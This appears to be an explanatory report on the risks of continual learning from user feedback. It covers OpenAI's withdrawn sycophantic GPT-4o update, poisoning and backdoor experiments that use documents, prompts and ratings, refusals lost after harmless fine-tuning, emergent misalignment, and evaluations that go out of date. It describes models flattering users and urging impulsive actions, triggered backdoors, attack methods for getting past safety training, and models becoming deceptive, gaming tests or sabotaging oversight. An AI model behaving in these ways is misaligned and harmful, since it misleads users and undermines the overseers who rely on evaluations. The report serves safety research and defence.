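In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of learning from a mix of honest users and trolls. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. When all the users were honest, the model's error rate was 4%. When half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it rose to 31%. The best remedy was to compare each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other parts of the data, discard users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, and then discard any remaining suspicious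 labels. This cut the error rate to 12%.

When trolls sent only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe, the same filter raised errors from 21% to 28%. So by 2022 Meta had a partial defence against trolls, which was worth using on data collected for the next batch despite this known weakness.

### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more sycophantic, without any involvement from trolls. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of being accurate or useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published within a week of the withdrawal, reports that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

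GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined the successful ones into a single model and evaluated it before release. Training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which scored replies on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked them. The weight given to each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

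For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Simple ratings had also helped in Meta's research for BlenderBot 3, where one method of training on them raised a small model's share of good replies from 49.3% to 55.5%. The update also changed the use of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

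A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, then

$$\text{honest} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w,$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

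The honest reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below one third. If $w$ starts at zero, either of two changes that each add 0.2 would leave the honest reply ahead, but together they raise $w$ to 0.4, and training then favours flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its scores or weightings, and its real system is surely more complicated, but it describes this kind of tipping point.

The new model then went through OpenAI's usual review. The offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while.

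OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, an exercise it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to a few people's vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, which reduced the harm without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

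OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results were good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other offline tests and A/B experiments, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would also release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it said it would now announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

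OpenAI responded to the incident by adding checks between training and release, and it kept using user feedback. It did not promise to stop training on users' ratings or to update its models less often, and it did not say the incident had ruled out live learning. The new checks take time, especially those that need people, so they would make a five-hour cycle harder to adopt. But the incident can't explain why OpenAI was already releasing discrete, tested updates before April 2025.

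### Trolls and satisfied customers

The defences that developers built with Tay in mind would have done little to prevent GPT-4o's flattery. Meta's filter flagged users whose labels disagreed with what the rest of the data predicted. If most people prefer flattering answers, their ratings will agree with each other, and such a filter could discard ratings from users who give flattery a thumbs-down because they seem unreliable.

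Shuster and colleagues saw a hint of the problem in 2022, when they asked paid reviewers to rate messages that BlenderBot 3's users had already rated. The reviewers agreed with 79% of the dislikes but only 70% of the likes. Part of that gap may come from the method, since the researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of three reviewers disliked it. Still, the result fits OpenAI's finding that complaints are more informative than praise.

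The two cases also differ in how the change reached the public. Tay may have been learning live with nobody checking the results, though its mechanism remains unknown. The GPT-4o update failed even though it was periodic retraining with several layers of tests, the arrangement developers prefer to live learning.

Faster updates could be even more dangerous. If OpenAI's full review missed a conspicuous change in personality, a shorter review would presumably miss more. During that review, only experienced staff who talked with the model noticed anything, and it's hard to see how a company could get reliable results by repeating those conversations every five hours. OpenAI also needed about two days of full public use to recognise the problem. On a schedule like Cursor's, it would have released nine or ten more updates in that time, each trained on reactions to a model that was already too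 agreeable.

Slow drift would be harder to catch than a sudden change. Suppose each update made a model just 0.5% more likely than the last version to endorse a user's bad plan. An A/B test between neighbouring versions would almost certainly miss so small a difference. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at five hours each, the model would be about 65% more likely to endorse the plan than the original. Comparing each version with a fixed older checkpoint would reveal the change, but only if the comparison measured how often the models endorsed bad plans. In April 2025, OpenAI did not require such a measurement before release.

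A counterargument is that faster updating also makes faults easier to find and undo. OpenAI combined many adjustments into one large update and afterwards could only say that each "may have played a part". A company that releases smaller updates has fewer changes to check when something goes wrong, and loses less work if it returns to the previous checkpoint. Public use also revealed in a few days what the offline tests had missed. According to MIT Technology Review, Misha Bilenko, then head of machine intelligence at the Russian technology company Yandex, said in 2018 that Tay showed how important it is to be able to fix problems quickly, but added that this is not easy.

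This reply is more convincing about repair than about detection. Once OpenAI's staff understood the problem, they reduced it within hours and removed it in about a day. Before that, the A/B test had favored the flawed update, perhaps because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just trained the model to improve. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so running the test more often doesn't reveal the problem. Similarly, Cursor's staff found Composer's excessive clarifying questions by watching something other than the reward.

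Fast reversal also has limits as a safeguard. Restoring a checkpoint repairs the model but doesn't help someone who has already quit a job because ChatGPT called the idea brave. Microsoft took Tay down within 16 hours, but people were still asking its executives about it seven years later.

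## Experiments on data poisoning

The users whose ratings skewed GPT-4o meant no harm, but a malicious user can attempt data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. If a developer trains on conversations or ratings, such a user can influence the replies that other people get later, whereas a hostile prompt in a conversation nobody trains on affects only that conversation.

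Periodic retraining on users' feedback has the same weakness, but live learning makes the attacker's job easier. Anthropic, which helped to run the largest poisoning experiment so far, argues that attackers are limited more by the difficulty of getting examples into the training data than by the number they need. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that difficulty for comments posted on public web pages. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To place 250 comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which don't take comments, and then wait for somebody to train a model. On a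 service with live learning, the attacker only has to type and click, and may be able to see within hours whether the attack worked.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest, though some of the smallest models were trained on only 6 billion. The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (in this case, writing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

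The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens, and failed at every size with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model.

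Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This is closer to what a live-learning service does. They tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 switch to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A backdoor that made a Llama model comply with harmful requests followed the same pattern.

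The main limit of the pre-training result is that the models were only taught to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safeguards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. Anthropic also notes that nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models. Cursor's Composer 2 is about 77 times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

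Further training can also weaken planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 models, then trained them on examples of the correct behaviour. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, then gave the models ordinary instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one roughly ten times larger kept less than 15%. A model that keeps learning from its users would continue to receive honest examples, which might weaken a backdoor in the same way, but an attacker could also keep adding poisoned ones.

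### Poisoning with prompts and ratings

In all of those experiments, the attacker wrote the text that the model was trained to imitate. A chatbot's users usually can't do that, because they choose the prompt and rate the reply, but the model writes the reply.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study first posted in July, tested whether an attacker can poison a model using only prompts and ratings. The attacker gets the model to produce a falsehood some of the time and gives a thumbs-up whenever it does. Training then makes the falsehood more likely, and the effect can carry over to people who ask ordinary questions about the subject. The researchers trained models with 7 billion weights on a mix of such examples and ordinary feedback.

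In the first test, researchers poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples to teach the model about an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. In the second test, which used false financial news, the model picked the planted claim 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack, even when the researchers diluted 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. In the third, the model learned to write code that skips a security check in 60% of open-ended answers. Its scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed in any of these cases, so a developer who checked only such scores would not have noticed the attacks.

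The multiple-choice results are weaker than they look. Each question offered two answers, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% shows that the model no longer reliably chose the true answer, but not that it had learned the false claim. The 65% result is better evidence of that.

When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the animal is, the attack mostly failed. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model gave the same answers as before. It repeated planted claims only when they poisoned half of 10,000 examples, and then in just 16% of answers. No attacker could expect to supply half of a large company's feedback. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to induce because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often, whereas the claims about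 the invented animal contradicted what the model had already learned.

The effect was also small under a second training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The false description appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The paper calls these results comparable to those of the first method, but 11% is far below 51%. The experiments also used simulated feedback logs, and the models had none of the private safeguards that a commercial service may use.

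*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found a gap between learning a preference and acting on it. Two models were trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. They learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all of those pairs, but this carried over only partly to the replies they wrote to new prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker may need many poisoned preferences to mislead a model trained on preferences collected in advance.

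How easily an attacker can poison a model depends heavily on the training method. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tried to plant a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests. Under DPO, an attacker who poisoned only the preferences needed to poison 2% of them for complete success. PPO is an older method that first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well with it. Under PPO, poisoning even 5% of the preferences had almost no effect. Poisoning only an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitates example answers, also failed, because clean preference training afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

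But poisoning both stages worked, even under PPO. The later training seems to have switched the backdoor off without removing it, and a few poisoned preferences switched it on again. If a deployed model learns from its users, their feedback might revive a dormant backdoor that the model picked up from the public web and the developer's tests missed. However, Sanderson and colleagues tested ordinary training stages, not a running service.

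### A million ratings a day

Suppose a service receives a million ratings a day and trains on all of them once a day. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, an attacker might need about 100, as in the diluted test of false financial news. If it depends on their share of the data, the attacker would need about 10,000 a day to match the 1% in that test, or more than 100,000 to match the 10% in the test with the invented animal.

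Hillel and colleagues believe that the number of poisoned examples matters most, but their most diluted mixture had 100 ordinary examples for each poisoned one. If a service trained once a day on a million ratings, 100 poisoned ratings would be one in 10,000, 100 times more dilute than anything they tried. If it trained every five hours, as Cursor did, each update would use about 208,000 ratings, and 100 poisoned ones would still be about 20 times more dilute.

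The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues come closer, since their largest training sets held 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to their results for GPT-3.5:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $b$ the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate towards 100%. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives $b \approx 37$ when $n$ is 100,000 and $b \approx 39$ when $n$ is a million. The real runs needed more than that, between 50 and 90, but the formula suggests that ten times as much honest data would cost the attacker only about two more examples.

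This result may not apply to ratings, though it would be alarming if it did. The attackers in these experiments wrote the answers themselves, and a thumbs-up teaches a model less than a written answer does. The poor results in open-ended tests suggest that the difference is large. Other formulas could also fit the same results, according to the paper. We don't know whether an attacker would need a hundred ratings or a hundred thousand to influence a service of this size.

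A company can also change how many ratings an attacker must submit by choosing what to train on. If it trained on a random 10,000 of the million ratings it received each day, an attacker who wanted 100 in the sample would need to submit about 10,000. The attacker would therefore have to supply about 1% of all ratings, even if the effect on the model depends only on the number of poisoned ratings it trains on. However, the company would discard 99% of its feedback.

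### Filters, account limits, delay and rollback

Filtering works well when the poisoned text is openly harmful. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated chat service that trained on each user's messages. The attack used 100 conversations that moved gradually towards a harmful request. A safety model that screened each message flagged all of them before the final request, on average at about the seventh of twelve messages.

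Poisoned examples that look ordinary are much harder to catch. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 normal ones from a mathematics dataset. They tried three anomaly detectors and an AI judge in various configurations, most of which found none. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters on data designed to change how a model treats particular subjects. On one measure, the attack concerning Ronald Reagan succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and at least 92% of the time after an AI judge had filtered the data. Paraphrasing every example lowered the success rate to 70%.

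False facts pose a different problem, because a filter has to distinguish them from true news. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) trained small models on a stream of true and false claims as the claims arrived. One common approach is to train the model on the claims that are most surprising to it, since these are probably new. But a false claim about a familiar fact is also surprising, and models trained this way learned 84% to 93% of all the false claims.

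Metales and Grabenheinrich then had AI judges screen each claim before training. Two real judges let through only 4% to 6% of the lies about known facts and almost none of the lies about invented people. They also rejected every new truth that came without a source. When a real-world fact had changed and a trusted source confirmed it, they accepted the change only 30% to 40% of the time, because it contradicted their existing knowledge. The Madrid programmer's correction is this kind of change, since the library function existed when the model was trained but no longer does. A filter as strict as these judges would block much of what live learning is supposed to provide.

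The researchers addressed this by accepting any claim that a trusted source supported, even if it contradicted the model's beliefs. This recovered many of the real changes. But when an attacker planted sources supporting 30% of the lies about known facts, 65 of every 1,000 claims the model learned were lies, compared with 41 with the judge alone. For a coding assistant, the sources would presumably include public documentation and forums, some of which anyone can edit.

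Limiting how many ratings each account can submit makes an attack harder, even if the service can't tell which ratings are poisoned. If the service counted at most five ratings per account per day, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100 poisoned ratings in a day, and 2,000 accounts to submit 10,000. One determined person could easily manage 20 accounts, but 2,000 would require something like a botnet, which a company has a reasonable chance of noticing. How much a limit helps therefore depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of poisoned ratings or by their share of all ratings, which is still unknown. A daily limit is also less effective against an attacker who spreads the ratings over weeks.

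Testing each update and rolling back the bad ones is poorly suited to finding poison. Metales and Grabenheinrich built such a test as their main defence and were disappointed. It checked whether the model had retained a set of unrelated facts, and restored the previous weights if it had lost too many. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, lies made up 15.3% of the learned claims without the test and 14.7% with it. The share of true new facts that the model learned fell from 67% to 40%, because each rollback discarded truths and lies together. A lie about one fact barely affects the others, so testing the others doesn't reveal it. Cursor's checks before each Composer release could miss poison for the same reason, since a planted preference for one insecure setting need not lower a score for general coding ability.

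Backdoors are even harder to find by testing, because they do nothing until somebody uses the trigger. One of the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned scored within about one percentage point of the clean version on each of seven standard benchmarks. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor effectively from a deployed model, so the company would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the attack.

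Waiting before training on feedback is a simpler defence. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Live learning gives up part of this advantage, because the defender has hours instead of weeks to inspect them, and an attacker who can see how earlier ratings changed the model can adjust later ones. A company could hold feedback for a month and examine it, but that would be periodic retraining.

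The risk of poisoning is a good reason to prefer periodic retraining, but there is little evidence that any company prefers it for that reason. Developers know about the risk. Anthropic's researchers took part in the work on 250 documents, and Hillel and colleagues say they contacted the major providers. Yet OpenAI did not stop training on users' ratings after the GPT-4o incident, and Cursor updated Composer's weights every five hours using users' reactions. Both companies evidently thought the risk was manageable in those settings.

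### Pooled weights and individual weights

When users share weights, one attacker can affect all of them. Giving each user separate weights confines the damage, and an experiment by Feng and colleagues shows what damage is still possible. Their service gave each chat session its own adapter, trained it on every message the user sent, and deleted it when the session ended. They ran the same hostile conversations with training on and off, on four models of up to about 8 billion weights.

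Learning raised the models' compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points. For one Llama model, compliance rose from 15% to 31%. Part of a hostile conversation's effect comes from having its text in the context, which would also influence a frozen model. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers gave one model the final request without the preceding conversation. The original model complied in 1% of cases and the adapted one in 8%, so the weight changes alone had increased compliance. The effect was narrow, since the adapted model complied with only 2.1% of harmful requests from other sessions.

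Nobody else is directly harmed in this case, because the attacker has corrupted only a private copy. But the developer still has a problem, because the attacker now has a model that is more willing to help with something dangerous. A detector that checked the adapted model for signs of poisoning, rather than the messages, missed all 73 successful attacks on the model researchers tested it with. A company with millions of individual adapters would therefore have to rely mainly on screening the data used to train them.

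The user can also be the victim of the planted text that Goedecke warned about, if the assistant trains on the web pages, emails and code it reads. The programmer's assistant might read a forum post that recommends turning off a security check, and keep giving the same advice in her later projects, long after the post is no longer in its context.

Feng and colleagues trained only on what users typed, so they did not test this route. Two of their other results suggest it may be difficult. Training on harmless text about the same topic removed most of the attack's effect, and two subtler kinds of hostile conversation, which avoided openly harmful requests until the end, gained no consistent advantage from the training. But an adapter that learns from one person has little data, so to be useful it has to learn a lot from each example. Souly and colleagues found that this helps attackers. When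 they raised the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, from their lowest setting to their highest, the number of poisoned examples needed fell from 90 to 20.

Memory features have an advantage here because a stored note can include a record of its origin. *Forget to Improve* (2026) describes an agent whose memory gives low priority to entries of doubtful origin. Planted entries succeeded nearly 80% of the time without this check and never with it, unless the attacker could forge the origin. A developer could apply the same check before training an adapter, for example by excluding everything the user didn't type. That would keep out the forum post unless the programmer pasted it into the chat.

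## Experiments on further training, and the validity of safety evaluations

Even without an attack, training on honest, useful conversations can erase abilities a model had before and weaken the safety behaviour that evaluators measured. This gives developers a reason to be cautious, but if models that learn unattended usually get worse, companies may also have no product good enough to release.

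### How new training overwrites old behaviour

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different lessons adjust many of the same weights in a neural network. A toy model with two weights and the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows the effect. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$. A new lesson requires the answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only $w_1$ affects that answer, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0. The model now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 2 to 1.

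The toy model can satisfy both lessons with the weights 0 and 2. Training on the new lesson alone doesn't reach those weights because nothing in the new data affects $w_2$. Training does reach them if the developer mixes the old example back in, a remedy called replay.

The same thing happens with billions of weights. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients, meaning the directions in which the error on the old and the new material rises fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the new material changes the old error by about

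$$-\eta \, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and learning the new material also reduces the error on the old. If they conflict, the old error rises. Ordinary training never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, so nothing prevents that rise.

Safety behaviour is exposed to the same process because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nothing separates the weights that produce refusals from those that produce abilities. Refusals may be especially fragile. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites research which found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. Examples of useful work nearly always start by helping, so a model trained on thousands of them may become less likely to start with a refusal.

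### Whether live learning works yet

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested one of the simplest forms of continual learning. They taught a model with 4 billion weights 20 invented facts, such as "a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C". They taught the facts one at a time and merged each update into the weights before starting the next. After the last fact, they asked the model about the first 19.

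The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training that repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% after training on 24 varied examples per fact. On Cursor's five-hour schedule, 20 updates would take a little over four days.

The later lessons made the model forget the earlier ones. In a second experiment, the researchers taught it one fact and then ten more. It correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact when the researchers taught the later facts with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they used repeated statements. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect a lesson just by teaching it well, and when a model learns from its users, they supply the later lessons.

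*In-Cell Learning* reports tests on models of up to 27 billion weights, although its long sequences of updates used models of 8 billion or fewer. A model trained on 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. When the same facts were taught in stages, it recalled 31.0% with replay and considerably less without it. In another test, an 8-billion-weight model learned six tasks in succession and kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned of each earlier task. But its score on newly taught material fell from 76% at the first task to 38% at the last in one run, and from 82% to 45% in another.

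In that experiment, saving up the facts and training on them together put about twice as many into the model as training on them as they arrived. This gives developers a commercial reason, unrelated to safety, to prefer periodic retraining.

Goedecke makes a related argument based on what companies sell. If training on a customer's logs quickly taught a model the customer's codebase, he would expect every major coding company to offer that as a leading product, and they don't. Such a product might also be missing because it is too expensive to run, but the argument has the advantage of not relying on companies' stated motives.

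Google researchers have tried to reduce forgetting by redesigning the model. Titans, first published in December 2024, runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model. The memory network changes its own weights during use when it receives surprising input, according to Transformer.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) took this further. It describes a standard language model as one whose attention mechanism adapts to every new token while most of its weights never change after training. The paper's design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at speeds between these two extremes. The faster blocks pick up new material while the slower ones preserve what the model had already learned.

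The researchers trained Hope models with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights from scratch. The larger one averaged 58.0 on language and common-sense tests, against 53.4 for a standard model of the same size. The researchers also converted Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to a version of the design. In one test, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in its context. The standard method lost most of what it had gained. A version with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the results the standard method achieved when it learned each language separately.

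These are real improvements, but the tests are very different from a service that learns from millions of people for months. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was not a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the training data and decide when each part of the model should update. Liu also thinks models with several learning systems could become very hard to control, because it is difficult to tell which system caused a mistake.

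The scale is also small. The Hope models trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and *Proteus* (2026), which extends Hope, used the same sizes. Cursor's Composer 2 has more than 700 times as many weights as the larger of these. Google may have gone further in private, but its published results don't show a method ready for a frontier model.

The strongest evidence against the "it does not work yet" explanation is that Cursor updated Composer every few hours and measured improvements. However, Cursor pooled the reactions of many users on a fairly narrow task, and its staff twice had to fix the reward. Its results don't show that a general-purpose model could improve without supervision, or from one person's conversations.

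For that kind of learning, the evidence suggests that developers have no obviously good product to hold back. Safety could still be a reason they have been slow, partly because losing safety behaviour is one of the ways a model gets worse.

### Lost refusals after harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that ordinary training data can make a model more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers sent models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the share with the worst score. After one round of training on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a Llama 2 model.

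Mixing in 250 safety examples reduced the GPT-3.5 figure to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%. With Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Training separate weights for each user would probably require both, so it may carry a greater risk of this loss.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that such losses are inherent in fine-tuning and not only a result of hostile data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that adding harmful examples to harmless datasets made the losses worse.

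Live learning would involve many rounds of training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three harmless tasks in succession: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples of each and tried all six orders. They then sent the models 240 harmful requests and 500 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In separate runs, they added replay, mixing 500 examples of good refusals and good answers into each round and training the model to keep its outputs on those examples close to the original model's.

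| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights), original | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| after three tasks | 33.5% | 12.3% |
| after three tasks with replay | 1.1% | 72.3% |
| Mistral (7 billion weights), original | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| after three tasks | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| after three tasks with replay | 7.4% | 61.5% |

The order of the tasks mattered a great deal. The Llama model's compliance with harmful requests rose only to 10.4% when it trained on science questions first, but ended at 47.7% on average when it trained on them last. The effect of a batch of data therefore depends on the model's earlier training, and inspecting the batch is not enough to predict it. In a live service, that earlier training would depend on what users had done.

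Replay prevented the loss of refusals, but it also made Mistral refuse most of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Scores on the three tasks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both problems.

The table also suggests that users might prefer the less safe model. The original Llama model refused 72% of harmless requests that looked risky, but after ordinary training it refused only 12%, so many people would find the new version more helpful. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings could see them improve while the model's compliance with harmful requests rose almost sixfold. OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

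Guo and colleagues found an even larger loss when they trained a Llama 2 model on medicine, law and code in turn. Its score for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. When they added 10% safety data to each round, it fell only to 64.8. As in the other experiments, the researchers trained small models to imitate written answers. Training on rewards may do less damage to safety, and a large developer would monitor training more carefully, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to a frontier model.

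Developers have known about this problem for years and still let customers train models. Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication in 2023. Two years later, OpenAI's fine-tuning service was still available for the poisoning experiments described in the last section, and Google sells adapters for Gemini. With such services, a company can screen the data beforehand and test a finished checkpoint. This suggests that the risk of losing safety behaviour doesn't by itself stop developers from allowing further training, but being unable to check for that loss might.

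### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training on a narrow fault can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model, and that it did not arise from secure code or from insecure code presented as educational. The result with educational code suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

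In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and found the same effect from bad advice in health, law, car maintenance and other fields. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. This too caused broad misalignment, even though the model received only a score, much as it would from a thumbs-up.

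Users of a live-learning service could reward bad answers without knowing it. A programmer may accept insecure code because it runs, and someone may like financial advice because it is encouraging. But the experiments used high concentrations of bad examples, and the effect depended on the proportion of bad data. When the researchers rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, they did not find broad misalignment, but the model did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

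If most of the feedback in a service is sensible, ordinary use might therefore correct some of these faults before they spread. Depending on that would be unwise, since the GPT-4o update went wrong with feedback from ordinary users.

### Why evaluations expire

If a safety evaluation takes two weeks (336 hours) and a company ships a new checkpoint every five hours, it could release about 67 new versions before the evaluation ends. The evaluators' report would describe a model that had been replaced almost two weeks earlier.

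The company could evaluate every checkpoint, but it would have about 67 evaluations running at once, and each result would still arrive two weeks late. If it held back every checkpoint until its evaluation finished, it would be back to periodic retraining.

An old evaluation keeps some value after the first update, and most five-hour updates would probably change little, but it is hard to know when the changes have added up enough to make the evaluation unreliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this gradual loss of validity to a half-life and gives several ways it could happen. For example, a coding assistant might learn about software exploits from security researchers with good reasons to discuss them. It might also learn to give in when users object to a refusal, because those users usually turn out to be legitimate. The experiments on lost refusals indirectly support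 the second possibility, while the first is more speculative.

Continuously repeating the tests creates another problem, because if the evaluators' conversations enter the training data, the model could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that machine-learning students learn that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". A developer could exclude known test accounts from training, but tests that resemble ordinary use are useful partly because they are hard to identify.

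Giving each user their own version of the weights would multiply the work of safety evaluation. Wilf-Townsend observes that there could be at least as many models as users. He asks what an audit would be worth if a pharmaceutical company's everyday use gradually added dangerous knowledge to its own copy. The developer might have tested the original model thoroughly without ever examining that copy.

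### What the rules require

The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly call for new tests when a model becomes more capable. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company evaluates each new frontier model it plans to release, incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in deployment that mean its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

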